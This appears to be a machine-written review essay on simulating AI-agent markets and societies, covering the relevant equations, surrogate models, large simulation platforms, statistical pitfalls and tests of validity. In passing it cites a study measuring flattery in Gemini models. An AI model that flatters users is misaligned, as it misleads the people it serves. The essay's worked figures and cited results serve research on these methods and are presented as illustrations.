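| How do differences among users shape a market? | Agent-based simulation with simple rules | Individuals with their own preferences and memories | Anything the rules don't mention | Minutes to hours |
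| How do agents react to a warning or a sales pitch? | Language models as agents | Decisions of particular models | Other models and instructions | One or more model calls per decision |
| Does an effect seen with 50 agents persist with a million? | Surrogate, a cheap imitation of a language model | Decisions measured in advance | Situations that nobody measured | A few dollars of model calls, then a laptop |
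| How do people and agents affect each other? | Mixed experiment | Real people alongside real models | Large groups and long periods | Payment for every participant |

### What short equations can show

The replicator equation describes how shares change when successful options spread. If a provider has a share *x* and gives its users a utility of *f*, and the average utility across all users is *m*, its share changes each period by

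*x*(*f* − *m*).

If provider A gives a utility of 0.6, provider B gives 0.5, and each starts with half the market, the average utility is 0.55. Under the replicator equation, A then gains 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points, in the first period and has 99% of the market after about 45 periods. The equation suits markets where successful agents are copied, like the one in which Liu and colleagues regularly removed the poorest agent and copied the richest. But it has no randomness, so two equally good providers would keep their starting shares forever. To study path dependence, a researcher needs a model in which chance changes the shares, such as the Pólya urn.

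A mean-field model assumes that every agent reacts to the population's average behaviour. The earlier formula for the two translation services was a mean-field model, since it used only A's total share and ignored which agents had asked which. This is a good approximation with ten thousand agents, but with a hundred, chance could easily have reversed A's small lead.

Averages can also mislead in large populations if agents receive different information. Suppose agents leave a host when they expect to wait more than 55 seconds. Half of them see a forecast of 40 seconds and half see 60. The average forecast is 50, so a model of the average agent predicts that nobody leaves, but half of them do.

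Queueing models describe waiting. In the simplest one, requests arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* per second, and a host can handle an average of *μ* per second. The average time from arrival to answer is

1/(*μ* − *λ*).

A host that can handle ten requests a second takes 0.2 seconds to finish a request when five arrive each second, one second when nine arrive, and ten seconds when 9.9 arrive. Retries and backup hosts usually make these times too hard to calculate with a formula. A discrete-event simulation can include both by keeping a list of coming events, such as an arrival, a finished request or a timeout, and jumping from one to the next.

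Network models show whether something spreads or dies out. If an agent that believes a false message contacts eight others, and each has a 10% chance of believing it, the agent convinces 0.8 others on average and the message dies out. With 20 contacts, it convinces two and the message spreads. The pattern of connections matters as well as the average. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) found that a mean-field model was accurate for epidemics in which everyone was connected to everyone else. The model failed on networks with a few highly connected members when conditions were near the point where an epidemic starts to spread. In an AI ecosystem, a popular router or tool would be one of these members.

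### A complete market simulation

Agent-based simulation follows each decision-maker separately. The framework of Kim and colleagues, whose seven-model market appeared earlier, begins with populations defined by role. Users ask questions, generators write answers, retrievers find evidence for the generators, and routers pass requests on. Arrows in a graph show who may call whom, such as users calling generators and generators calling retrievers.

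The graph can't contain loops. In Liu and colleagues' market, every agent both hired others and worked for them, so a modeller would have to split each agent into separate client and contractor roles.

A user's utility from a provider is

*U* = *αQ* − *βC* − *γL*,

where *Q* is the quality of the answer, *C* its cost and *L* the delay. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* can differ between users, since a lawyer may care more about quality and a student more about cost. Kim and colleagues suggest that users choose at random, with better providers more likely to be chosen. A standard rule for this, called logit choice, gives A a probability of

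*e*^(*kU*_A) / (*e*^(*kU*_A) + *e*^(*kU*_B)),

where *k* is the user's sensitivity to differences in utility. With two providers that don't call anyone else, the whole simulation has eight steps:

1. Create the users. Give each one weights for quality, cost and delay, and a starting estimate of each provider's utility.
2. Set the permitted choices. Here, every user may call A or B.
3. Pick the users who act in this round and give each a question.
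4. For each of these users, turn the estimated utilities into probabilities and draw a provider.
5. Score the provider's answer and calculate the utility the user actually received.
6. Move the user's estimate for that provider part of the way towards this utility.
7. Record the choice and go back to step 3, until the last round is over.
8. Calculate each provider's market share and retention, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI).

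#### One round in numbers

Suppose a user has weights of 1 for quality and 0.5 each for cost and delay. A answers 90% of questions correctly, with a cost of 0.4 and a delay of 0.2 on scales from 0 to 1. B answers 70% correctly, with a cost and a delay of 0.2 each. If the user's estimates are accurate, they are

*U*_A = 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6 and *U*_B = 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.5.

With a sensitivity of 10, the chance of picking A is *e*⁶/(*e*⁶ + *e*⁵), or about 73%.

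Say the user picks A and gets a wrong answer. The quality is then 0, and the utility is −0.3. If the user moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards this result, it becomes

0.6 + 0.1 × (−0.3 − 0.6) = 0.51,

and the chance of picking A next time drops to 52%. A correct answer would have raised the estimate to 0.61 and the chance to 75%.

If a thousand users with these weights start with accurate estimates, about 731 choose A in the first round, which gives an HHI of about 6,070. With the same two utilities, the replicator equation eventually gave A almost the whole market. Under logit choice, a user with accurate estimates keeps choosing B about a quarter of the time, however popular A becomes.

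The result also depends heavily on the sensitivity. If *k* is 1 instead of 10, A gets 52% of the first choices, and if *k* is 50, it gets 99%. A modeller can therefore produce almost any degree of concentration without changing the providers. A study should base the sensitivity on data from real choices or report results for several values.

Retention is the fraction of a user's next *m* choices, after first trying a provider, that go to that provider. If a user tries A and then picks it for six of the next ten questions, A's retention for that user is 60%. Retention means little without the provider's market share. A user with a fixed 73% chance of picking A each time has an expected retention of 73% without any loyalty or lock-in. But a provider with 5% of the market and 60% retention probably suits a group of users especially well.

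#### Reusing recorded answers

Kim and colleagues suggest that competitions could use recorded answers in place of live models. Seven models answering 500 questions each would produce 3,500 answers. A researcher could rerun the market thousands of times with different users at almost no extra cost. These reruns would show how much of a provider's success was luck. Recorded answers don't work if providers change their prices, learn from customers or slow down when busy. The researchers have published a Python package, marketplace-eval, that includes their original example and lets others replace its parts.

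### The limit of scale

Simulations quickly become expensive when a language model makes every choice. In the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, 50 agents each chose a road 59 times, after a random assignment on the first day, so one run needed 2,950 model calls. A run with a million agents would need 59 million. At a tenth of a cent per call, a run would cost about $3 with 50 agents and $59,000 with a million. The main experiment's 40 runs would cost $118 with 50 agents and about $2.4 million with a million.

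Researchers don't always need to simulate a larger population in full to find out whether it would behave differently. In *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) take each route by which information reaches agents and multiply *q*, the share of decisions the information reaches, by Δ, the amount it changes a decision it reaches. The sum of these products is the total effect, as long as the routes don't influence each other.

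A rule-based simulation of gossip shows why it helps to measure how many decisions information reaches separately from how much it changes them. Each agent that had been cheated told four others at random. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions that the gossip reached fell from 75% to 1.3%. When a public record replaced the gossip, the information reached about 93% of decisions and reduced giving by 0.48, or about 0.52 for each decision reached. With the same response but a reach of only 1.3%, giving would fall by less than 0.01, because agents just as willing to punish a cheat would rarely hear about one.

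Gossip stops working once a society reaches a certain size, which is proportional to the number of agents each report reaches multiplied by how long they remember it. In two simulated societies where reach and memory differed but their product was the same, gossip failed at the same size, about 63 agents. When the agents were language models, gossip led to ten punishments in a society of eight, but in a society of 64 it reached none of 945 decisions.

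The response Δ can also change with population size, depending on how a message is worded. Changing the stated population size had no detectable effect on how language models responded to a message that five participants had reported someone, unless the message also gave that number as a percentage of the population. Researchers should therefore test the exact message at several stated sizes before using the formula to extrapolate.

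### Platforms for large populations

Simulations with language models typically have a few hundred or a thousand agents, according to *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026). Several platforms simulate many more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes AgentSociety, which simulates city life, and OASIS, which simulates social media. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) introduces YuLan-OneSim, a general engine for social experiments. The two largest are APS, described in *APS* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), and Light Society, described in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025). All five simulate people, but simulating a market of AI agents would pose the same computing problem.

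| Platform | Reported population | How it saves time or model calls |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSociety | More than 10,000 | Runs on many machines and controls agents' behaviour more strictly |
| YuLan-OneSim | 100,000 at once | Runs agents in parallel on many machines |
| OASIS | Up to 1 million | Leaves some agents inactive and handles some actions without a model call |
| APS | 10 million | Asks selected agents and applies their answers to similar ones |
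| Light Society | More than 1 billion | Replaces most model calls with a small neural network and reuses stored answers |

The number of agents in a simulation is a poor guide to how many decisions a language model made. *GenWorld* (2026) criticises another platform, MobileCity, for gaining speed partly by switching off its language-model components in large simulations.

#### Ten million agents with 209,900 calls

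Zheng and colleagues simulated eight rounds of public opinion about an imaginary chemical attack on a subway, with five options in each round. Asking all ten million agents in every round would take 80 million calls. Their system made 209,900 calls and finished in 26.6 hours instead of 9.6 days.

The system first groups agents with similar profiles and questions a few from each group. It bases the other members' answers on those of the most similar agents it questioned. It also questions the most unusual agents directly, since no other agent's answer is likely to fit them.

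It then questions a random sample of the agents that received borrowed answers. Suppose the borrowed answers imply that 60% of the sample support closing the subway, but only 50% do when asked. The system lowers its estimate for the whole group by ten percentage points. In a test with 10,000 agents, this check reduced the error from 0.075 to 0.019, compared with using the same number of calls to question more agents without a check. An error of 0 means that the distribution of answers exactly matches a full simulation.

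Accuracy fell as the population grew. With 10,000 agents, the system made about 26% of the calls a full simulation would need, and the final error was 0.014. With 10 million agents, it made 0.26% of the calls, and the error was 0.094. In the larger run, only 54% of individual agents had the same answer as in the full simulation. The two runs used different language models, so scale may not explain the whole difference.

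This method would be risky in a study of crowding. If three of an agent's five closest matches choose server A, the system counts the agent as 60% for A in its totals but carries it into the next round as having chosen A. When most agents have a similar majority nearby, nearly all of them end up at A, even if real agents would have split 60 to 40. Reusing stored answers can cause the same problem if every agent with the same prompt gets the same answer. Storing a probability and drawing each agent's choice separately is safer. Even then, the simulation would miss real correlations, like those that a shared ID number caused among the agents described earlier.

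#### Whether a billion agents were necessary

Guan and colleagues simulated how opinions spread through a network of one billion agents, built from 10,000 profiles of real survey respondents. The best-connected fifth of the agents were influencers, and in each round 1% of them tried to change their contacts' opinions. A small neural network, trained on a language model's answers, determined whether they succeeded.

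Across five runs with different random choices of influencers, the results had a spread of at most 0.006% of the average. If this spread shrinks with the square root of the population, as sampling noise does, it would still be below 0.2% with a million agents, which would be precise enough for nearly any question about average opinion. A billion agents are useful mainly for studying very rare events, or for showing that the software can handle that many.

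Simulating more agents also can't correct errors in the neural network, because every agent uses it. Guan and colleagues tested the network in a smaller society of 10,000 agents by letting it make 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the decisions, and opinions followed similar paths each time. But a surrogate needs to be tested again for each new task. When Zheng and colleagues adapted this approach to their subway scenario with ten million agents, its error was 0.264, almost three times that of their own system.

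### Cheap imitations of language models

Some surrogates are simple enough to run on a laptop. Itkin replaced each language-model agent with a formula with two to twelve adjustable numbers. In a simulated economy, one formula predicted whether a household would work and how much it would spend. Itkin fitted it to 3,000 decisions by a DeepSeek model, which cost $0.44.

Whether a model of the average agent stays accurate in a large population depends mostly on what the agents see. Suppose hotel-booking agents all react to the same city-wide price index. Individual differences then average out, and the error halves each time the number of agents quadruples. If the agents are split among five booking sites that each show a slightly different index, adding agents doesn't help, because there are still only five independent signals. The model has to treat each site's agents as a separate group.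 If each agent reacts mainly to its neighbours, the model has to include the network that connects them.

Itkin tested the predictions about shared and group signals on 13 sets of decisions by models from five developers, and the predictions held for 12 of the sets. The method also reproduced a known critical point of the minority game to within 13%. It therefore seems suitable for testing whether an effect grows or fades with population size, but less suitable for precise forecasts.

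A surrogate can predict individual decisions well but the group's behaviour poorly. During a simulation, its earlier outputs affect its later inputs, so a small error can change every situation that follows. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) examined 9,455 recorded discussions among language models. Giving the surrogate the opinions of an agent's neighbours improved its predictions of individual opinions in all 16 settings. Whether this also improved forecasts of the group's opinion depended on the questions, the network and the other information the surrogate had.

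Ezaki and colleagues had a related problem in their circle experiment. A run with 17 agents and 100 steps took 1,700 model calls, so they tried to replace the language model with a surrogate. The surrogate correctly predicted that an agent would stay put when the others were spread evenly around the circle. But it predicted the same for some of the lopsided patterns that arose in group runs, where an agent using the language model would move. They had to revise the surrogate to distinguish these cases, and then tested it on 44 new runs. Training data for a surrogate should therefore include situations that arise when agents interact in groups.

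### Language models or simple rules

Many objections to simulating with language models are about using them as stand-ins for people. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* notes that language models tend to reproduce only a narrow, typical part of human behaviour. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), cooperation in groups of agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had in a human experiment, but the individual agents followed different patterns from the people.

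These objections matter much less when the subject is an ecosystem of AI agents, because the models are then the systems being studied. If the agents vary less than people do, a simulation should reproduce that, since it is one of the main reasons they crowd into the same choices.

Language models also react to things that a modeller might not think to include. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an open simulation from Microsoft in which customers' AI agents search for businesses, negotiate with the businesses' agents and make payments. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made response speed 10 to 30 times as much of an advantage as quality. A simulation based on *αQ* − *βC* − *γL* would have given speed whatever weight the modeller chose.

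The road experiment is even stronger evidence. Ezaki and colleagues compared their language models with simple learners that used logit choice, as in the worked example above. They measured imbalance as the distance of a road's share from one half, so 0 means an even split and 0.5 means everyone took the same road. Publishing the previous day's travel times reduced the language models' imbalance from 0.48 to 0.23 but raised the learners' from 0.06 to 0.44. A planner who relied on the learners would have expected publishing the times to increase congestion, when it actually reduced congestion among the language models. The learners also couldn't react to the warning that many drivers might follow the tip, because their rules couldn't take a sentence as input. Better rules might have matched the language models more closely, but the researchers would have needed to observe the models' behaviour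 to write them.

Simple rules are much better than language models for finding causes, because researchers can remove a single term from a rule but not from a language model's reasoning. *Too Human to Model* (2025) argues that a simulation should reduce a process to its essential mechanism, whereas language models add conversation and need extra machinery for memory and emotions. In one rule-based society, Wu and Xiao found that the effect of reputation disappeared as the population grew. When they removed the term that divided each reputation update by the number of agents, the effect stayed at about −0.45 in every population.

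The rules in a rule-based simulation also stay the same from one day to the next, whereas a commercial model's behavior can change while its name doesn't. Using one such model, Wu and Xiao saw the share of agents that gave to an unknown partner rise from about 0.6 to 0.93 within days.

Sometimes adding a language model slows a simulation without improving it. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) used a well-known simulation of housing segregation, in which agents move if too few of their neighbours are similar to them. For one agent, a language model decided which neighbours were similar. The overall pattern stayed the same, but the program ran much more slowly. This was an easy case for rules, since only one agent changed and its task had a right answer.

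The language models in a simulation may also differ from those in the market. Researchers often use small, cheap models with short instructions, while real agents may have stronger models, tools and months of memory. Schmidt Sciences suggests developing smaller models that faithfully imitate the most advanced ones. This would be difficult, given how differently two of OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna, responded to the same road tip.

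#### Using both

A researcher can limit language models to the decisions that need judgement. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) does this with simulated bank customers, who choose from a fixed set of actions.

The benchmark market of Dave and colleagues was also a hybrid. In a second version, the researchers replaced its language models with rules, which let them run each condition 50 times instead of ten. Secrecy moved the gap between scores and satisfaction in the same direction in both versions for 12 of the 13 benchmarks, so that result probably doesn't depend on how the companies reason. In a small side comparison, however, the effect on market concentration had opposite signs in the two versions. Running both versions takes little extra work and helps identify the questions for which the choice of agent matters.

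Saving a simulation's state makes it easier to compare language models. *BazaarBench* (2026) runs a second-hand market with 100 agents for 30 simulated days and saves its state. It then continues from the saved state with a different model behind 20 of the agents, while the other 80 keep their model and all 100 keep their goods and histories. If the result differs from a continuation with the original model, the cause is either the new model or chance, and repeating both continuations can distinguish the two.

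### Adding people to the simulation

Neither rules nor language models can reliably predict how people will respond to AI agents. In the mixed road groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, which would have been hard to guess from groups of only people or only agents. Averaging the results from those two kinds of group isn't reliable either. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the share of agents in groups that had to agree on how to describe things, and the results didn't shift steadily from the human pattern to the AI one as that share increased.

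Mixed experiments are expensive and small. Ezaki and colleagues needed 480 people for 36 groups of 20, and they couldn't reset a group and try a different message on the same people. Such experiments are probably best used to test a few predictions from cheaper simulations, especially at the shares of AI agents where those simulations show behaviour changing.

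## How to tell whether a simulated result would hold outside

A simulated result has external validity if it would also hold outside the simulation, where agents have different prompts, owners and competitors. No single test can establish this, so the table applies six to claims from experiments described earlier.

| Test | Study | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough independent runs | Ezaki and colleagues | A warning lengthens trips on two roads | Passes: trips were longer in all ten pairs of runs |
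| Comparison with random or simple-rule agents | Chong and colleagues | Copies of the weaker model play the minority game with skill | Fails: they lost 0.26 points per round, and agents flipping coins would lose about 0.25 |
| Changed wording or data format | Ezaki and colleagues | GPT-5.4 mini agents line up on a circle without being told to | Fails: they did so when given a summary, but never when given lists |
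| Other models and newer versions | Ezaki and colleagues | Naming the quieter road keeps traffic fairly balanced | Fails: trips took 64 minutes with GPT-5.4 mini and 92 with GPT-6 Luna |
| Larger populations | Ashery and colleagues | Agents settle on a shared letter | Passes: groups of up to 200 did so too |
| Comparison with real records or human groups | Ezaki and colleagues | Drivers who hear the warning crowd onto one road | Fails for people: their trips took 62 minutes, compared with 96 for agents |

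A failed test usually narrows a claim without making it worthless. For claims about AI ecosystems, the last test would ideally use records of real AI agents' behavior rather than records of human groups.

### Counting runs instead of decisions

The unit of analysis is whatever counts as one independent observation. When agents interact, this is normally the run (one complete simulation from a fresh start), because each agent's choices affect what the others do next. Counting each decision as an independent observation is called pseudoreplication, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes as having one experimental unit, "observed a million times".

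The main road experiment had 118,000 decisions but only ten runs for each message. Adding the warning lengthened trips by 27 to 32 minutes in every pair of runs. If the warning had no effect, the chance of all ten differences having the same sign would be 2 × (½)¹⁰, or 0.2%. With three pairs it would be 25%, however many agents each run contained. The minority-game pilot made 31,900 model calls but had only one to three runs for each mix of agents.

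*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on whether a test counts individual copies of a model or whole runs. Each run had eight copies of one model, which answered a personality questionnaire at the start and end. In some runs, the copies read briefing documents and discussed a budget for 30 rounds, while in others they did neither. Answers changed more in the runs with briefings and discussion. In one of the study's two scenarios, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was 0.2% when the test counted individual copies and about 5.5% when it counted whole runs.

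The study's title overstates its evidence about conversation. When each copy wrote only to itself, the effect was about three quarters as large as when copies talked to each other, and the difference could be due to chance. Much of the change may therefore come from having a long history, whether or not that history includes other copies. The run is still the right unit of analysis, because copies that talk to each other share part of their history.

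### Why a thousand calls are not a thousand minds

More runs give a more precise estimate, but only for the same model and prompt. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, put about 224 short stories to each model 30 or 50 times, producing 6,338 to 11,200 answers per model. The models nearly always gave the same answer when a story was repeated, so those answers held only as much information as 214 to 296 independent ones. Two of the 20 models, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, made identical choices on every story for which they gave valid answers.

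The earlier formula for correlated reviewers also applies to repeated answers to one prompt. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Gemini models, collected 8,830 answers to 350 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, so the roughly 25 answers per prompt were equivalent to about five independent ones, and the whole collection to about 1,700.

Combining different models may add little accuracy if they make similar errors. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to predict the results of 961 survey questions. They counted a model as worth 20 respondents if its predictions were as accurate, on average, as a random sample of 20 people. Individual models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents. The best combination was worth only 25, whereas all 16 together would have been worth 207 if their errors had been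 unrelated. Asking one model to play 16 different people wasn't consistently more accurate than asking it directly for the percentages.

Even a simulation of a million agents is evidence about only one way of making decisions if they all run on one model.

### Testing the wording on more than one model

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The instructions described the agents as strategic players who wanted the highest payoff. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when this description was a bulleted list instead of a paragraph. The format changed the cooperation rate by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only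 1 for DeepSeek V3.2, so a researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that format didn't matter.

The road warning did better, though not perfectly. One rewording left the agents stuck on the crowded road as before, but with another, trips took 83 minutes instead of 95.

These checks are affordable for a small game. Testing five wordings on three models, with ten runs of each combination, takes 150 runs. At the earlier estimate of about $3 for a run with 50 agents, that would cost about $450.

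### When the population is too small

A small population can give the wrong answer even if every agent follows the assumed rule. In the minority game, with *ε* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.8 as before, the herding formula of Chong and colleagues predicts that a stronger model loses its advantage when 25% of agents use it. That figure is the limit for an infinitely large population. The exact crossover is at 30% with 11 agents, 27% with 31 and 26% with 101.

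The crossover moves because each agent is part of the crowd it is trying to avoid. At 25%, the expected votes for the two sides are equal when everyone is counted. A stronger agent usually picks the quieter side, so without its vote the others lean slightly towards the crowded side, and its usual choice is still a little better than the alternative. A weaker agent's usual choice benefits in the same way, but less, because its habit is weaker. The effect is very small in a very large population, where one vote hardly matters.

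The size of the advantage changes much more with population size than the crossover does. When three of 11 agents (27%) have the stronger model, they average 0.05 points per round more than the weaker agents, calculated over all possible combinations of choices. In an infinitely large population with the same share, they would average 0.8 points less than the weaker agents. Even with 1,001 agents, the paper's approximation puts them only about 0.37 points behind.

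Researchers can correct for this by running several population sizes. Here the error in the crossover shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, so the crossover is roughly *a* + *c*/*N*, where *a* is the limit. Two small populations are enough to estimate it:

0.30 = *a* + *c*/11 and 0.27 = *a* + *c*/31, which gives *a* ≈ 0.25.

This works only if the error shrinks smoothly. In the rule-based gossip simulation described earlier, gossip stopped working at about 63 agents, and runs with 11 and 31 agents might have shown little sign of that.

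### Forecasting a real model release

Kim and colleagues propose checking three parts of a market simulation:

- **Queries.** The simulated users' questions should resemble those of real users. Researchers can compare them with usage logs or ask experts to review them.
- **Interactions.** The market should respond sensibly to deliberate changes. If researchers slow one model down, for example, it should keep fewer of its users.
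- **Metrics.** Measures such as retention should distinguish better models from worse ones, and providers shouldn't be able to improve their scores without serving users better.

They also suggest ranking the models by simulated market share and comparing the result with a public leaderboard of downloads or market shares. This is a useful first check, but very different market shares can produce the same ranking. In both of their scenarios, Qwen3 finished first and Kimi K2.5 second, yet Qwen3's share was 36% in one and 58% in the other. A simulation could also get the ranking right only because better models tend to be more popular.

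Forecasting a change would be a harder test. When a developer releases a new model, researchers could do the following:

1. Set up the simulated users from usage data up to the day before, and add the new model with its price and test scores.
2. Run the simulation 100 times and publish a forecast of every model's market share four weeks later, with a range.
3. After four weeks, compare the forecast with usage data from a router such as OpenRouter.
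4. Compare its error with the errors of simple forecasts, such as no change at all.

Suppose models A, B and C have 50%, 30% and 20% of requests, and A's developer releases model D. Four weeks later, the shares are 32% for A, 29% for B, 19% for C and 20% for D. A simulation had forecast 36%, 29%, 20% and 15%. Half the sum of the differences is 5%, which is the share of requests the simulation assigned to the wrong model. A forecast of no change would have misassigned 20%. A simple rule that also gave D 15%, but took it from the other three in proportion to their shares, would have misassigned 10.5%. The simulation did better than this rule because it correctly forecast that D would take requests mostly from A.

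When a market is changing little, a forecast of no change will be hard to beat. For 44 poll questions that Bang and colleagues examined, results from a few weeks earlier were as informative as a survey of 286 respondents, while the models' predictions were only as informative as surveys of between 18 and 86.

Researchers should publish a simulation's forecast before the outcome is known, because language models tested on an old release may have read about what happened. Bang and colleagues found a possible case with Claude Fable 5.2, which was worth 345 respondents on a well-known American survey but only 13 to 79 on six others.

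One release is also just one observation, so the simulation should be tested on perhaps ten releases before anyone relies on it. Success would still be weak evidence about companies that buy directly from one developer, because OpenRouter's customers switch unusually easily.

### Criticisms and replies

Language models may have already learned how an experiment is supposed to end. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised this criticism of the naming-game experiment. They showed its rules to 14 models and asked what the set-up resembled. Most identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a choice that had just worked. Fewer predicted that everyone would end up making the same choice. The agents may therefore have been reproducing published research instead of developing a convention of their own.

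Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models they asked all thought they were playing against one partner. If every agent stuck to its first successful choice, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. The models' knowledge of the game also doesn't explain why some groups favoured a letter that single agents didn't prefer, or why a determined minority could overturn a convention.

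The reply is convincing about these results. The criticism still matters for claims about people, because a model may have learned its behaviour from studies of people. It also matters in one way for real AI agents. An agent booking hotels may not recognise its situation as a textbook game, so it could behave differently from an agent in an experiment.

Another criticism, made in the systematic review *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), is that the field hasn't adequately addressed validation. The review warned that language models could make this old problem of agent-based simulation worse. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) explains that a language model's decision rules are hidden in its trained parameters, so researchers can't inspect them like ordinary rules. Dave and colleagues responded to such concerns by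 checking whether their language-model agents behaved coherently.

Ye and colleagues discuss three objections to their own demand for more testing:

- **All research methods are sensitive to small choices.** They agree, but reply that other fields have developed standard ways to deal with this.
- **Simulations should only suggest hypotheses.** They reply that researchers already use them to evaluate policies, which requires the strictest tests. A claim about why something happens needs less testing than a policy claim, and an exploratory study needs the least.
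- **Testing everything costs too much.** They recommend concentrating on the choices most likely to affect the claim and reporting what remains untested.

### Why scale and fidelity conflict

In its 2026 funding call, Schmidt Sciences asks for simulated environments that can scale to a realistic number and variety of agents and are faithful to the behaviour of the most advanced models. The environments should be externally valid, with clear limits on when to trust their results. They should also be safe, so that dangerous group behaviour can't escape, and reproducible, so that other researchers can compare methods.

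On a fixed budget, increasing fidelity (how closely the simulated agents resemble real ones) usually means simulating fewer agents. Suppose a researcher has $10,000 and wants ten runs in which each agent makes 50 decisions. If each decision takes one short model call costing a tenth of a cent, the money pays for 20,000 agents. A more realistic agent might use tools, search a long memory and take dozens of steps before deciding. At 50 cents per decision, the same money pays for only 40 agents.

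Small models that imitate advanced ones could ease this conflict, but only if they also behave like the advanced models in groups. Ezaki and colleagues trained three such models for the circle experiment, and only one had enough training data for the situations that arose in groups.

The other requirements can conflict too. An open-weight model can stay unchanged for years, which helps other researchers repeat a study, but many real agents use commercial models that change often. A sealed environment is safer but leaves out real customers and competitors. The call therefore also asks for better ways to build and check simulations using data from real deployments.

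### Possible or common

A simulation is best at showing that something can happen. One well-run experiment in which capable agents crowd onto one road is enough to show that capable agents don't always spread out on their own. But producing an effect in a simulation doesn't show that real cases have the same cause. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, quote a philosopher's example in which two sticks with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, although most people don't multiply that way. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) likewise argues that matching overall human behaviour is not enough and that researchers should examine the mechanism.

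To learn how often a failure will occur, researchers also need to know how common its conditions are. For one set of conditions, the frequency is

P(conditions) × P(failure given those conditions).

The road experiment estimates only the second factor. All ten groups that heard the warning got stuck, so the true rate under those conditions is probably at least 74%. A lower rate would produce ten out of ten less than 5% of the time. If 1% of real platforms had the same conditions, 0.74% to 1% of all platforms would get stuck for this reason, and if 30% did, 22% to 30% would. More runs would narrow these ranges, but only data from real platforms can show how common the conditions are.
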